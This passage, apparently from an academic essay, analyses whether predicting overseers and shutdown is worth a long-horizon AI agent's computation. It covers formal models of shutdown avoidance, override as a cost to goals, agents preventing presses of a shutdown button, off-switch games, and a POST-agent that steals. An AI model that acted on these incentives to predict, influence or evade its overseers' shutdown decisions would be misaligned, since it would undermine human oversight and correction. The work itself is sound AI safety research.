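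In this case, the value of a forecast does peak when the agent is most uncertain, because both possible mistakes lose the same number of points. The agent scores 40 points less than it could have if it chooses the large plan and gets the small allotment, or chooses the small plan and gets the large one. It also has more to gain than in the shutdown example, since choosing correctly avoids the whole loss.

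A forecast that is right 80% of the time has a gross value of 12 if the allotments are equally likely. If the thinking lowers the payoff by 5, the net value is 7, so premises 2 to 5 all hold. If the large allotment has a probability of 0.9, the same forecast has no value, because even after a forecast of a small allotment, the large one would still have a probability of about 69% and the agent should keep to the large plan.

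The agent might also find a plan that it can adjust later. Suppose this flexible plan yields a utility of 90 with the large allotment and 50 with the small one, slightly less than the best plan in each case. If the allotments are equally likely, its expected utility is 70. A perfect forecast is then worth 10 instead of 20, so adapting can partly substitute for prediction.

A possible shutdown can change the value of a budget forecast. Suppose only the original large and small plans are available, the allotments are equally likely, and there is a 20% chance that the overseers will halt the project before either plan produces anything. A forecast of the halt alone is worth nothing, because both plans are worthless if it happens. The risk of a halt reduces the value of a perfect budget forecast from 20 to 16, because the choice of plan matters only if the project continues.

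In other cases, the answers are worth more together than separately. In the dollar version of Howard's bidding problem, learning both the company's cost and the lowest competing bid is worth about $302,000, while the separate values add up to about $292,000. The difference can be more extreme. Suppose an ambitious plan is worth 100 if the agent gets a large allotment and is allowed to finish, and nothing otherwise. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being met, and a safe plan is always worth 60. Good news about only one condition raises the expected value of the ambitious plan to just 50, so the agent should still choose the safe one. Knowing both answers is worth 10, because a quarter of the time the agent can get 100 instead of 60. An agent that valued the questions one at a time would see no reason to think about either.

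## Whether the answers matter for almost any long-horizon goal

The research agent gained from a shutdown forecast because of the particular payoffs in its table. If reports had reduced its payoff less, or if the risk had been lower, the same forecast would have been worth little or nothing. Premise 7 is that the earlier premises hold for almost any long-horizon goal, so the support for it can't depend on one set of payoffs. The obvious place to start is the long horizon, since it is the one thing these goals have in common.

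### What a long horizon adds

A discount factor, g, is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how patient an agent is. The agent values a reward one step away at g times its full value, a reward two steps away at g² times, and so on. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, combines discounting with a constant risk of shutdown. If an agent earns 1 at every step while it runs, and its overseers shut it down with probability h at each step, its expected total value is

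V = 1 / (1 − g(1 − h))

| Risk of shutdown per step | Patient agent (g = 0.99) | Impatient agent (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 1.98 |
| 2% | 33.6 | 1.96 |

A 1% risk takes away half of the patient agent's expected value but only 1% of the impatient agent's. The risk works exactly like extra impatience, so a patient agent facing it gives future rewards the same weight as an agent facing no risk with a discount factor of 0.9801.

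This is good support for premise 1, since patient agents have much more to lose. Premise 3 also requires the risk to change which option is best. Suppose the patient agent could give up its steady income of 1 per step for a venture that yields nothing for 50 steps and then 2 per step. With no risk of shutdown, the venture is worth 121 and the steady income 100. With a 1% risk, the venture is worth 37 and the steady income 50. If the agent thinks these two levels of risk are equally likely, learning the true level before choosing is worth about 6.7. The impatient agent should keep the steady income whatever the risk, so it would gain nothing from learning the level.

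If the venture paid 2 per step from the start, it would be worth twice as much as the steady income at every level of risk, so even the patient agent would have no use for a forecast. A long horizon therefore makes a shutdown forecast useful mainly when the agent must choose between earlier and later rewards. Many long projects, though not all, involve such a choice.

The formula also assumes that rewards stop when the agent does. This holds for a program that earns money only while it trades, but not for the timber program, because trees keep growing after a shutdown. A goal can therefore depend on the far future without depending much on whether the agent is still running then.

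### No question comes first for every goal

The statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem in 1951 that shows how rarely one source of information is better than another for every agent, whatever its goals. Source A is at least as valuable as source B to every expected-utility maximiser, in every decision, only if B is a garbled copy of A, meaning that someone who saw only A's reports could reproduce B's by adding random noise.

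Anyone who has a forecast that is right 80% of the time can turn it into one that is right 60% of the time by reversing it at random a third of the time. So no agent should prefer the 60% forecast, although some agents will find both useless.

Most pairs of sources have no such relation. Suppose the research agent faces a 20% risk of a halt and can use one of two warning systems. The first is an alarm that sounds before every halt, but also in half of the runs that finish. The second is a tip-off that is never wrong, but comes before only half of all halts. The value of each depends on how much the agent gives up to write its interim reports.

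| What the reports take from the payoff | Value of the alarm | Value of the tip-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 |

When the reports take 10, the agent would normally write them, but if the alarm stays silent, it knows it can safely skip them. When they take 30, the agent would normally press on without writing them. After an alarm, the chance of a halt is only one in three, which is too low to change its decision, but after a tip-off, a halt is certain. The two agents should therefore choose different warning systems, even though they hold the same beliefs and face the same risk.

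Under Blackwell's condition, when questions have exact answers, one answer is at least as valuable as another to every agent only if it settles the other. Knowing the day of a shutdown settles whether it will happen this year, so no agent should prefer to know only the year. But knowing the company's plans does not settle which tree disease will spread, and some agents will find the answer about disease more useful.

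Predicting overseers therefore cannot be the most valuable use of thought for every possible goal. Premise 7 could still be true, because it covers only "almost any" long-horizon goal. But it depends on an assumption about which goals count and how to weigh them, and writers on instrumental convergence disagree about this.

### Override as a cost to every goal

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) tries to defend generality without weighing goals, by arguing that human override lowers the expected success of any goal in a very broad class. Let X be how much of its goal an agent could expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, v the probability that overseers intervene, and L the average loss if they do. The agent can then expect X − vL, a calculation that doesn't use the content of the goal. If X is 100 and L is 60, the agent can expect 94 when v is 10% and 88 when v is 20%.

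Clark's claim depends on several conditions:

- The goal requires the agent to keep operating, and to keep the same goal, for some time.
- Human existence and welfare are not part of what the goal consists in.
- The agent treats its goal as settled. It expects interventions neither to teach it anything useful nor to correct mistakes it would otherwise make.
- The agent's preferences are complete and consistent enough to represent with a single utility scale.
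- Only the overseers' willingness to intervene varies. Their ability to intervene, the resources they supply and the damage done by an intervention stay the same.

Clark concedes that with all these conditions the claim is "nearly analytic", or close to true by definition, because if interventions only ever do harm, more of them must do more harm. The interesting question is how many agents meet the conditions.

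He argues that the problem extends even to some benevolent goals. An agent whose goal is human welfare would defeat its own purpose by destroying humanity. But its overseers are a small part of humanity, and they may intervene because of legal liability, competition or political pressure, which may have little to do with welfare. The agent can therefore expect overrides to set back its goal to some extent, and it may benefit if they become less likely.

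This supports premise 1 but leaves premise 3 open. If the possible loss is the same 6 points for every option, it doesn't affect the agent's choice, just as adding 1,000 to every payoff wouldn't. Clark similarly distinguishes having an incentive to reduce the risk of override from merely having something to regret: the agent has the incentive only if some way of reducing the risk would gain it more than it gives up.

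In one respect, the value-of-computation argument assumes less than Clark does, because predicting an intervention can be useful even to an agent that welcomes it. An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes might do its riskiest work just before a review and leave routine work until afterwards. To plan this way, it would need to predict the review, though for the opposite reason to an agent that feared one.

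### Goals drawn at random

Another way to interpret "almost any goal" is to imagine that an agent's goal is drawn at random. Gallow does this in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires as a function that scores every possible world by how much she would like it. He then spreads probability over all such functions, describes a decision, and works out which option a rational Sia would probably choose. An option is convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be if she picked an option at random.

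Gallow finds three such biases. Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her desires, and options that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive improvement or acquiring resources. Whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one.

Gallow also points out that having something may be useful for most goals even when pursuing it is not rational for most agents. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he does not try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. Likewise, knowing an overseer's plans could be useful to an agent even when trying to work them out is not rational.

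Clark replies that his claim needs no distribution over goals. If a goal requires continued operation, an early shutdown makes success less likely, whether or not most other goals also require it. This is a fair answer about premise 1, but it cannot show that such goals are common. Clark also accepts that one cannot predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

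Neither of them addresses how often a forecast would be useful to an agent with random desires, but a simple model gives an answer. Suppose the agent has n options and can't affect whether a halt happens. Each option leads to one outcome if there is a halt and another if there isn't, and the utilities of all these outcomes are independent random draws from the same continuous range. The probability that the same option is best in both cases is then 1/n. A perfect forecast is therefore useful to half of all agents with two options, and to 90% of agents with ten. With enough options, shutdown forecasts would meet Arbital's 90% standard for convergence.

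However, the model gives the same result for every other yes-or-no question. If an agent's desires are random over whole worlds, they are as likely to depend on the weather in Lima as on its own shutdown. Random desires can make the answers about overseers matter to nearly every agent, but only by making almost all answers matter. Assuming random desires also doesn't show whether an agent would gain enough from the answers to justify the computation needed to find them.

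However, if a halt leads to the same outcome whatever the agent has done, a forecast of the halt alone is worth nothing for any goal, as it was when the agent chose between two budget plans. Shutdown is worth predicting only when the agent's earlier actions still affect what happens afterwards, or when the agent's choice of rewards before the halt depends on how long it has.

### Options, information and survival

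Tarsney (2025) reaches a more favourable verdict on convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He treats an agent's utilities as random and assumes that swapping any two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, that every region of possible utility assignments has a non-zero probability, and that the agent is almost certain to care about something. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each.

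If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and others too, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it, and would give something up or take some risk to reach it. Tarsney's measure of power does not refer to the agent's particular goals, so these results are not just a consequence of defining power as whatever helps an agent, which Gallow had said would make the claim uninteresting.

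The results also cover information, including what an agent gains by extracting more from evidence it already has. Free learning never shrinks an agent's range of lotteries, and Tarsney connects this to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value. This is the closest result in this literature to premise 7, but it applies equally to every subject an agent could think about, and it covers only free learning, whereas thinking uses resources.

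Tarsney also seems to contradict Gallow about survival. Tarsney reasons that a dead agent has only one lottery available. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival keeps that option and usually adds others. This result does not apply when an agent must give up other options to stay alive, because it then gains some lotteries and loses others. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve such trade-offs. Gallow likewise finds a bias towards having more choices later, and denies only that this is the same as a bias towards survival.

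Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict what random agents will choose in situations that involve trade-offs. His example has four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving the other three at one in six each.

| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
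|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard-to-please agent (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tarsney's three assumptions don't settle which kind of agent is more common. Premise 7 has the same problem. If shutdown is the one bad outcome among many good ones, an agent may value warnings about it more than anything else. An agent that cares about one rare success may value information about how to achieve it more than warnings about shutdown, even if both agents are equally likely to be shut down.

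Tarsney expects convergence to be more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since almost all goals would benefit from the ability to bring about any outcome. He thinks convergence may reveal little where no agent can hope for anything close to that much power and seeking power means giving up other things. He leaves open whether the goals of real AI systems are even roughly random.

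### Goals that people train and combine

Real systems do not get their goals at random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises the objection, among others, that the existing theorems assume very little about designers. The theorems may establish what would happen if nobody exercised any judgment, but the important question is what will happen given the choices designers actually make.

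Krakovna and Kramar tried to account for training in a theorem about shutdown. They consider an agent that has learned a reward function under which it behaves perfectly in every situation it met during training. In an unfamiliar situation, it can either shut down or move to other unfamiliar states, including one that it can keep returning to. For any learned function that favours shutting down, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurring state gives another the agent could have learned. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, shutting down is a mistake under the second function. If both functions are equally likely, and there are several recurring states to swap with, most possible agents will avoid shutdown.

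Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. He points out that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one, since it has learned something about theft. Similarly, a system that has learned to respect requests may treat an unfamiliar shutdown request the same way. This reply is persuasive about systems with broad training, though Thorstad accepts that they don't behave perfectly in unfamiliar situations. The reply also makes premise 7 partly a question about training, which we can't settle with a theorem about all possible goals.

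Thorstad argues in both papers that it is a mistake to consider goals one at a time. In the earlier paper, he observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the later paper, he argues that even if survival helps with one of an agent's goals, we cannot infer anything about its behaviour without assumptions about its other goals and how much weight each has.

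This objection is weaker against thinking than against robbing banks. An agent with strong moral scruples may refuse to resist its overseers and still see nothing wrong with predicting them. But its other goals can make the prediction useless. Suppose the research agent also wants its overseers to have a record of its work, and values this at 15. Writing reports is then worth 105 if the run finishes and 65 if it doesn't, compared with 100 and 0 for pressing on. Writing reports is better in both cases, so even a perfect forecast is worth nothing.

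A forecast's value also depends on how much weight the agent gives the research project. If the project accounts for only a tenth of what the agent cares about, the 80% forecast that was worth 4.4 is worth 0.44, but producing it takes the same amount of time away from the agent's other goals.

### Three kinds of exception

Clark excludes any long-horizon goal that an agent could achieve by delegating it or by starting an irreversible process that no longer needs the agent. Suppose that if the overseers halt the research agent, another agent will take over the project and finish it without any interim reports, at a loss of only 5 points. Pressing on is then worth 100 if the overseers don't halt the first agent and 95 if they do, while writing reports is worth at most 90. The first agent should therefore press on either way and doesn't need to predict whether it will be shut down. It may still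 need to predict whether its overseers will appoint a successor.

Goals like this could be common among goals with the longest horizons. Few programs are likely to run for forty years without interruption, so an agent that wants a forest in forty years has good reason to plan for a handover. A longer horizon makes an early shutdown more damaging to agents that must finish the work themselves, but it may also make such agents rarer.

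Other goals favour stopping. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to destroy itself and can do so at once, so it should act without making any forecast. But a forecast can still help shutdown-seeking systems that must wait for their overseers. A different exception is Gallow's example of an agent that wants only to deliver some milk as soon as possible. Thinking about overseers would probably delay the milk, but the goal has a short horizon, so it does not count against premise 7.

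Goals that include deference are the hardest to classify. Thorstad compares a deferential agent to his dog, which wants to eat something horrible it has found but prefers to drop it once he asks. He adds that a request to shut down is also evidence that continuing will cause serious harm, so an agent that cares about the consequences of its actions should become more worried and may want to stop.

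An agent like this could still benefit from a forecast, since it would face the same decision about its interim reports. The forecast loses its value only if deference changes the payoffs. For instance, if the agent took a halt as proof that its results were worthless, the reports would preserve nothing of value, and it should never write them. A deferential agent may also be able to wait for the request instead of predicting it, if it can do everything necessary afterward.

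### Agents that ignore the chance of shutdown

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes building agents to which the probability of shutdown would not matter. Such an agent would have Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. It might prefer a ten-step life that makes more money for its user to one that makes less, but it would have no preference between any ten-step life and any twenty-step life, so in practice it would choose between them at random.

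Thornley's argument from there has several steps. Real choices are between lotteries over lives of different lengths, and he argues that a POST-agent would have no preference between two lotteries that have no lengths in common. He adds that a competent agent won't pay to move probability between things it has no preference between. Someone who would be equally content with any ice cream on a prize wheel has no reason to bribe the seller to favour one flavour. So the agent won't pay to change how long it is likely to run. With some further conditions on its preferences, Thornley proves that it will choose option X over option Y whenever

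Σ u(X given length l) > Σ u(Y given length l)

where both sums run over the possible lengths. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length. The POST-agent leaves these probabilities out.

The research agent's run has two possible lengths, completed and halted. If both lengths use the same utility scale, pressing on scores 100 + 0 = 100, and writing reports scores 90 + 50 = 140. The POST-agent should therefore write reports whether the chance of a halt is 1% or 99%. An ordinary agent would press on at 1%, because its expected utility would be 99, compared with 89.6 for writing reports. A forecast that only raises or lowers the probability of a halt cannot change the POST-agent's choice, so premise 3 fails and the forecast has no value.

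Designers can choose the scales so that the agent behaves as if each length had some other fixed probability. If a halted run counts for a ninth as much as a completed one, the agent acts as if the risk of being halted were always 10%, and it continues regardless of its evidence about the real risk.

Such an agent can still work towards distant goals. In one of Thornley's examples, it can earn its user $1 now or $3 later, with a small risk of shutdown in between. The quick option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. But ignoring the risk can also make it reckless. In another example, the agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it gets a further $100 if it keeps running. Stealing makes shutdown 99% likely, while honest work makes it 1% likely. An ordinary agent that cared as much about its user's money would work honestly, for an expected $100 instead of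 $3. The POST-agent steals, because stealing brings in an extra dollar whether shutdown comes early or late.

The theorem still allows predictions about overseers to matter in some ways, such as when they make the agent certain. The sums include only run lengths that the agent considers possible, so if a forecast completely ruled out a halt, the sums would exclude the halted run and the agent would continue. A forecast that is 99.9% accurate would not have this effect. Thornley argues that competent agents will never be completely certain about such things, since an agent that gave a length zero probability could not change its mind whatever evidence it later received.

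Suppose an agent could commit to following a forecast before hearing it, and the forecast is right 90% of the time. Following it is worth an average of 99 if the run is going to finish and 45 if a halt is coming. The total is 144, which is more than the 140 for always writing reports. Once the forecast arrives, however, the agent compares 100 with 140 again and prefers to write the reports regardless of the forecast. The forecast is therefore useful only to a POST-agent that can bind itself in advance, and only if it is right more than five times in six.

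Thornley calls a similar problem "managing the news" and thinks it is unlikely to be serious in practice, partly because binding oneself takes resources. But he also expects POST-agents to be able to make plans and stick to them, which is how they would avoid being exploited by traders for their incomplete preferences. It is unclear whether agents with that ability would also stick to a plan for using a shutdown forecast.

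Predictions about what will happen within a life of a given length can matter in a more ordinary way. If the research agent worked out that its overseers would throw its reports away after a halt, writing them would score 90 − 10 = 80, and it should press on. Predictions about its budget or about accidents can be just as useful to it as to any other agent. Accidents are included because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal. His example is a rubbish-collecting robot deciding whether to cross a busy road. A collision would leave it useless without changing when the signal comes, so it has reason to wait for a gap in the traffic.

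Thornley's agents are hard to count as exceptions to premise 7, because Arbital defines "almost any" over utility functions, and no single utility function can represent an agent that has no preferences between lives of different lengths. Clark excludes agents with incomplete preferences for the same reason. But an ordinary agent and a POST-agent could both be trying to grow as much timber as possible in forty years, and only the ordinary one would need to know how likely a shutdown was. Premise 7 therefore depends on how an agent treats its own lifespan as well as on its goal.

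Few such agents may ever exist outside experiments. Thorstad describes a simple grid in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent learns to press the button because it can then collect more coins. Agents trained to satisfy POST choose at random between the short run and the long one, and would still do so no matter how many coins the long run offered. Developers who want the most capable agent would have to accept that loss of performance.

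## Whether the agent can act on the answers

According to premise 3, the agent's best option depends on whether it will keep operating and what resources it will have. Whether this premise holds depends on the agent's goal and its situation, including what it already knows and which parts of the outcome it can affect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents such situations with causal influence diagrams and proves a rule for identifying from a diagram which facts could be worth learning.

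### Drawing a decision

A causal influence diagram has three types of node. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for the things it values. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the fact before choosing. The arrows never form a loop.

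Suppose a research agent must choose a work plan. Its overseers' review policy affects whether they halt the project. The work plan and any halt both affect the outcome, which is the agent's only utility node.

Review policy → Halt → Outcome ← Work plan

No arrow leads into the work plan, so the agent chooses it without observing the policy or the halt.

A fact X in a diagram has value of information if the highest expected utility the agent can achieve is greater with an arrow from X to the decision than without one. The definition covers only facts that the decision does not affect, because otherwise the agent would have to observe a result of its choice before making it.

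A diagram has arrows but no numbers, so it can show only whether a fact could have value. With a single decision, the rule is that X could have value if and only if

X is not d-separated from U_D, given D and Pa(D) without X

Here D is the decision, Pa(D) is everything the agent observes before choosing, and U_D is the set of utility nodes that the decision affects. X passes this test exactly when at least one choice of numbers would make it worth learning.

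D-separation is a test of whether learning one fact could reveal anything about another, given what the agent already knows. To apply it, follow every path between the two facts, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and look at each fact along the way:

- In a chain, A → B → C, knowing B closes the path.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, knowing B also closes the path.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, the path is closed unless the agent knows B or something that B affects.

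Two facts are d-separated if every path between them is closed.

Colliders are the least intuitive case. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use the example of a burglar alarm that a small earthquake can also set off. News of an earthquake is normally no evidence about burglars. But if the owner knows that the alarm has gone off, the news makes a burglary less likely.

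A collider can make an otherwise irrelevant question useful to the research agent. Suppose the agent notices an unexplained pause in its work that could be due to a stricter review policy or a faulty server. Before the pause, the server log had no bearing on the agent's choice of work plan. Now the log is worth reading, because finding no fault in it would make a stricter policy more likely.

### Removing arrows and options

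Some numbers show what the arrows contribute. Suppose the agent can run one long experiment or several short ones.

| | Project continues | Overseers halt it |
|---|---|---|
| One long experiment | 100 | 0 |
| Several short experiments | 70 | 40 |

The review policy is equally likely to be strict or lenient. Strict overseers halt the project 60% of the time and lenient ones 10% of the time, so the overall chance of a halt is 35%. The long experiment has an expected utility of 65, and the short experiments have 59.5. Learning whether a halt will happen would raise expected utility by 14, while learning only the policy would raise it by 6.

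In this diagram, the policy affects the outcome only through the halt, so if the agent already knew whether a halt was coming, learning the policy would be worth nothing. For the same reason, knowing about the halt must be worth at least as much as knowing the policy, whatever the probabilities and utilities. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh, 2013) shows how to rank some facts by the value of learning them, using their positions in a diagram, and suggests using the ranking to direct computation.

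Now suppose the overseers will not intervene until the results are in. This removes the arrow from the halt to the outcome, so neither forecast has any value. The forecasts also have no value if the arrow from the work plan to the outcome is removed instead. A halt might then still ruin the project, but nothing the agent learned could help it choose a better plan.

Suppose a halt would also close a second project, which is worth 1,000 points to the agent and which the work plan cannot affect. The halt would then be far more damaging, but a perfect forecast would still be worth only 14 points, because the rule counts only what the decision can affect.

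Removing an option can eliminate the value without changing the diagram. If the laboratory has equipment only for the long experiment, every arrow remains, but the agent has nothing to decide. The rule can therefore be used to prove that premise 3 fails, but not that it holds. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws one must already know what causes what.

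The proof also covers only a single decision, while an agent on a long project makes many. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) proves a corresponding result for a class of diagrams with several decisions, but it too shows only that a fact would be worth learning for some choice of numbers.

### Knowing, controlling and influencing

The value of control is what an agent would gain if it could set a fact as it liked. The research agent's expected utility would rise from 65 to 100 if it could rule out a halt, or to 90 if it could make the policy lenient.

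| | Value of knowing | Value of controlling | Can the work plan affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 14 | 35 | No |
| Review policy | 6 | 25 | No |

Neither value depends on whether the agent has any means of control. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once, even if it has no way to do so. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive. An agent can have one only if its decision affects a fact that in turn affects its utility. The diagram must therefore contain a path of arrows from the decision through the fact to a utility node.

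In this model, the research agent's work plan does not affect whether its overseers halt it, so the agent has no incentive to use the plan to influence their decision. It still has good reason to predict the decision and plan around it.

An agent can benefit from knowing something even if it would gain nothing by controlling it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues imagine a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat to stay fit. Dirty gym clothes are worth observing because they are evidence that the user has been exercising, but getting them dirty in some other way would not make the user fitter.

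Designers can sometimes remove an agent's influence over an outcome while leaving it a reason to predict that outcome. In another example, people ask a question-answering system whether a company will go bankrupt. If the system is rewarded for being right, it could predict bankruptcy and cause one by frightening investors. Stuart Armstrong's remedy is to toss a coin before each answer. On heads, people read the answer and the system's reward is zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the reward depends on its accuracy. The system then cannot affect the company, but the company's future still passes the test for value of information.

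*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that limits how far ahead an agent optimises. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can have a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, an agent choosing its current action has such incentives only over the next result, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It would gain nothing from steering a shutdown many steps later, but it would still benefit from knowing what its overseer approves of. Shortening an agent's planning horizon can therefore leave its overseer as one of the few things it benefits from predicting.

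The situation changes if the work plan affects the chance of a halt. Suppose strict overseers distrust the long experiment because they can't inspect it until it ends. They halt it 60% of the time, but halt the short experiments only 10% of the time. Lenient overseers halt either plan 10% of the time. The short experiments are now worth 67, and the long one is still worth 65. Learning the policy is worth 11.5, nearly twice as much as before. The agent can ask how the overseers would respond to each plan, but it can no longer simply ask whether a halt is coming, since that depends on its choice.

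The agent now has an instrumental control incentive over the halt, but acting on that incentive only means running experiments that the overseers can inspect. If the agent disabled a stop button instead, the diagram would have the same arrow from its decision to the halt. The arrow shows that the agent can influence the halt, but not whether the overseers would object to the method.

A forecast can even be useless to an agent with enough influence. Thorstad examines a theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or make it less likely that someone else will press it. The theorem has six assumptions, including that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will try to prevent a press however likely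 one is, so it doesn't need to estimate the risk. It would have more reason to predict a shutdown if preventing one meant giving something up.

### Why an observation is not a thought

The rule for value of information is about observations, and a fact can pass the test even when the agent has no way to learn it. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altimeter is broken beyond repair, but who would still benefit from knowing the altitude. Similarly, learning the review policy is worth 6 points to the research agent even if it has seen no evidence about the policy. Without evidence, the agent could use only general background knowledge in its deliberation.

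Carey and colleagues propose a second concept, the response incentive, which exists when every optimal way of deciding responds to changes in a fact. This requires a path of arrows from the fact to something the agent observes and has reason to use. Suppose the overseers' policy affects the wording of a memo, and the agent reads the memo before choosing its plan. The agent can then infer something about the policy and adjust its plan.

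This is closer to what premise 4 requires, but it is not essential, because the agent could also infer the policy from its causes. For example, it might know that a recent accident had made strict reviews more likely.

But even when the agent has the memo, these diagrams assign no value to thinking about it, because the theory assumes a decision-maker that makes perfect use of its observations without effort. The calorie program, for example, observes the user's step count, and a separate program uses the count to estimate how far the user has walked. The estimate has no value of information, because it contains nothing about the user's exercise that isn't already in the count. The same is true of the result of any deliberation. A bounded agent could still gain from working through the memo, as the concert organiser did from running the forecasting program. We therefore can't use the rule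 to show that such thinking is worthless or that it would succeed.

### When the overseers know better

So far the overseers have affected whether the agent succeeds, but not what counts as success. Now suppose the agent wants to do whatever its overseers would prefer, and they know more about their preferences than it does. If they halt the agent, that is evidence that it was about to do something they don't want.

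Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model this in *The Off-Switch Game* as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is whatever the action is worth to the human, or zero if it doesn't act. They prove that if the human always chooses what is best for herself, waiting is always at least as good for the robot as its other options. If the robot thinks the action could turn out to be either good or bad for her, waiting is strictly better.

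Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example of Russell's. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anywhere from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise Rob does nothing, which is worth 0, so asking has an expected value of 18.

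The gain comes from the information in her answer. If she answered at random, approving 60% of the time regardless of what she wanted, asking would be worth only 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never has negative value, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action would be good for her.

An agent can therefore defer to its overseer instead of predicting the answer. If Rob could predict Alice's answer perfectly, it would book only when she was going to approve, for an expected value of 18. But it can already get 18 by asking, so the prediction is worth nothing. If asking always lowered the payoff by 2, a perfect prediction would be worth 2. If asking lowered it by 12, Rob would do better to book at once than to ask, and the prediction would be worth 8. A perfect prediction is never worth more than the payoff Rob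 would lose by asking. An agent with many possible proposals might still need to predict which ones are worth putting to its overseers.

All this assumes that the agent is already trying to serve its overseers' preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on designing goals that let humans update them, notes that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. The timber program pursues timber regardless of what the company prefers, so it has no comparable reason to defer.

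The result also depends on the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to know when stopping would help, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Neth shows that very small errors can undermine deference. Suppose Rob is more confident and thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. Let e be the probability that it doesn't, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking if e is above about 1.2%. In the first version of the example, where Rob was less sure, asking is worth 18 − 26e, and he should ask unless e is above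 about 31%. An agent's confidence therefore matters as much as its overseers' reliability, and that confidence could be mistaken.

Deferring to Alice also differs from learning from her, because if Rob defers, it must do what she says and gives up the option of booking after she refuses. If it could listen to her and then decide for itself, listening could never make it worse off. But with a 2% chance of error, the confident version of Rob would book no matter what she said, so neither hearing her answer nor predicting it would be worth anything to it. The confidence that removes Rob's reason to defer can therefore also remove its reason to think about what she would say, unless she has some other way to stop the booking.

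Neth's other objection is that an AI agent might not value learning. The theorem about free information assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. Even an agent that maximises expected utility will know that its updating could go wrong, particularly since exact updating is often too hard to compute. If it gives any probability to such a failure, there will be some decision in which it should refuse free information. This doesn't show that such decisions are common. The objection also applies to deliberation, since an agent that expects to reason badly may be better off acting on its first estimate.

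Finally, the agent may know things that its overseers don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. Each combination is equally likely.

| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
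|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | 5 |

The assistant can ask permission to run the code but cannot say which version the code is for. If it always asks, the user should approve only on version 2, for an average payoff of 1. If it instead asks only about version 2 code, and runs version 1 code without asking because the worst result is a harmless failure, the average rises to 1.75.

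Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the user knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. An agent that shares its overseers' aims may therefore still need to think about its overseers, because whether it should ask them depends on what they know and how they will respond.

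## What thinking can find out, what it costs and what it displaces

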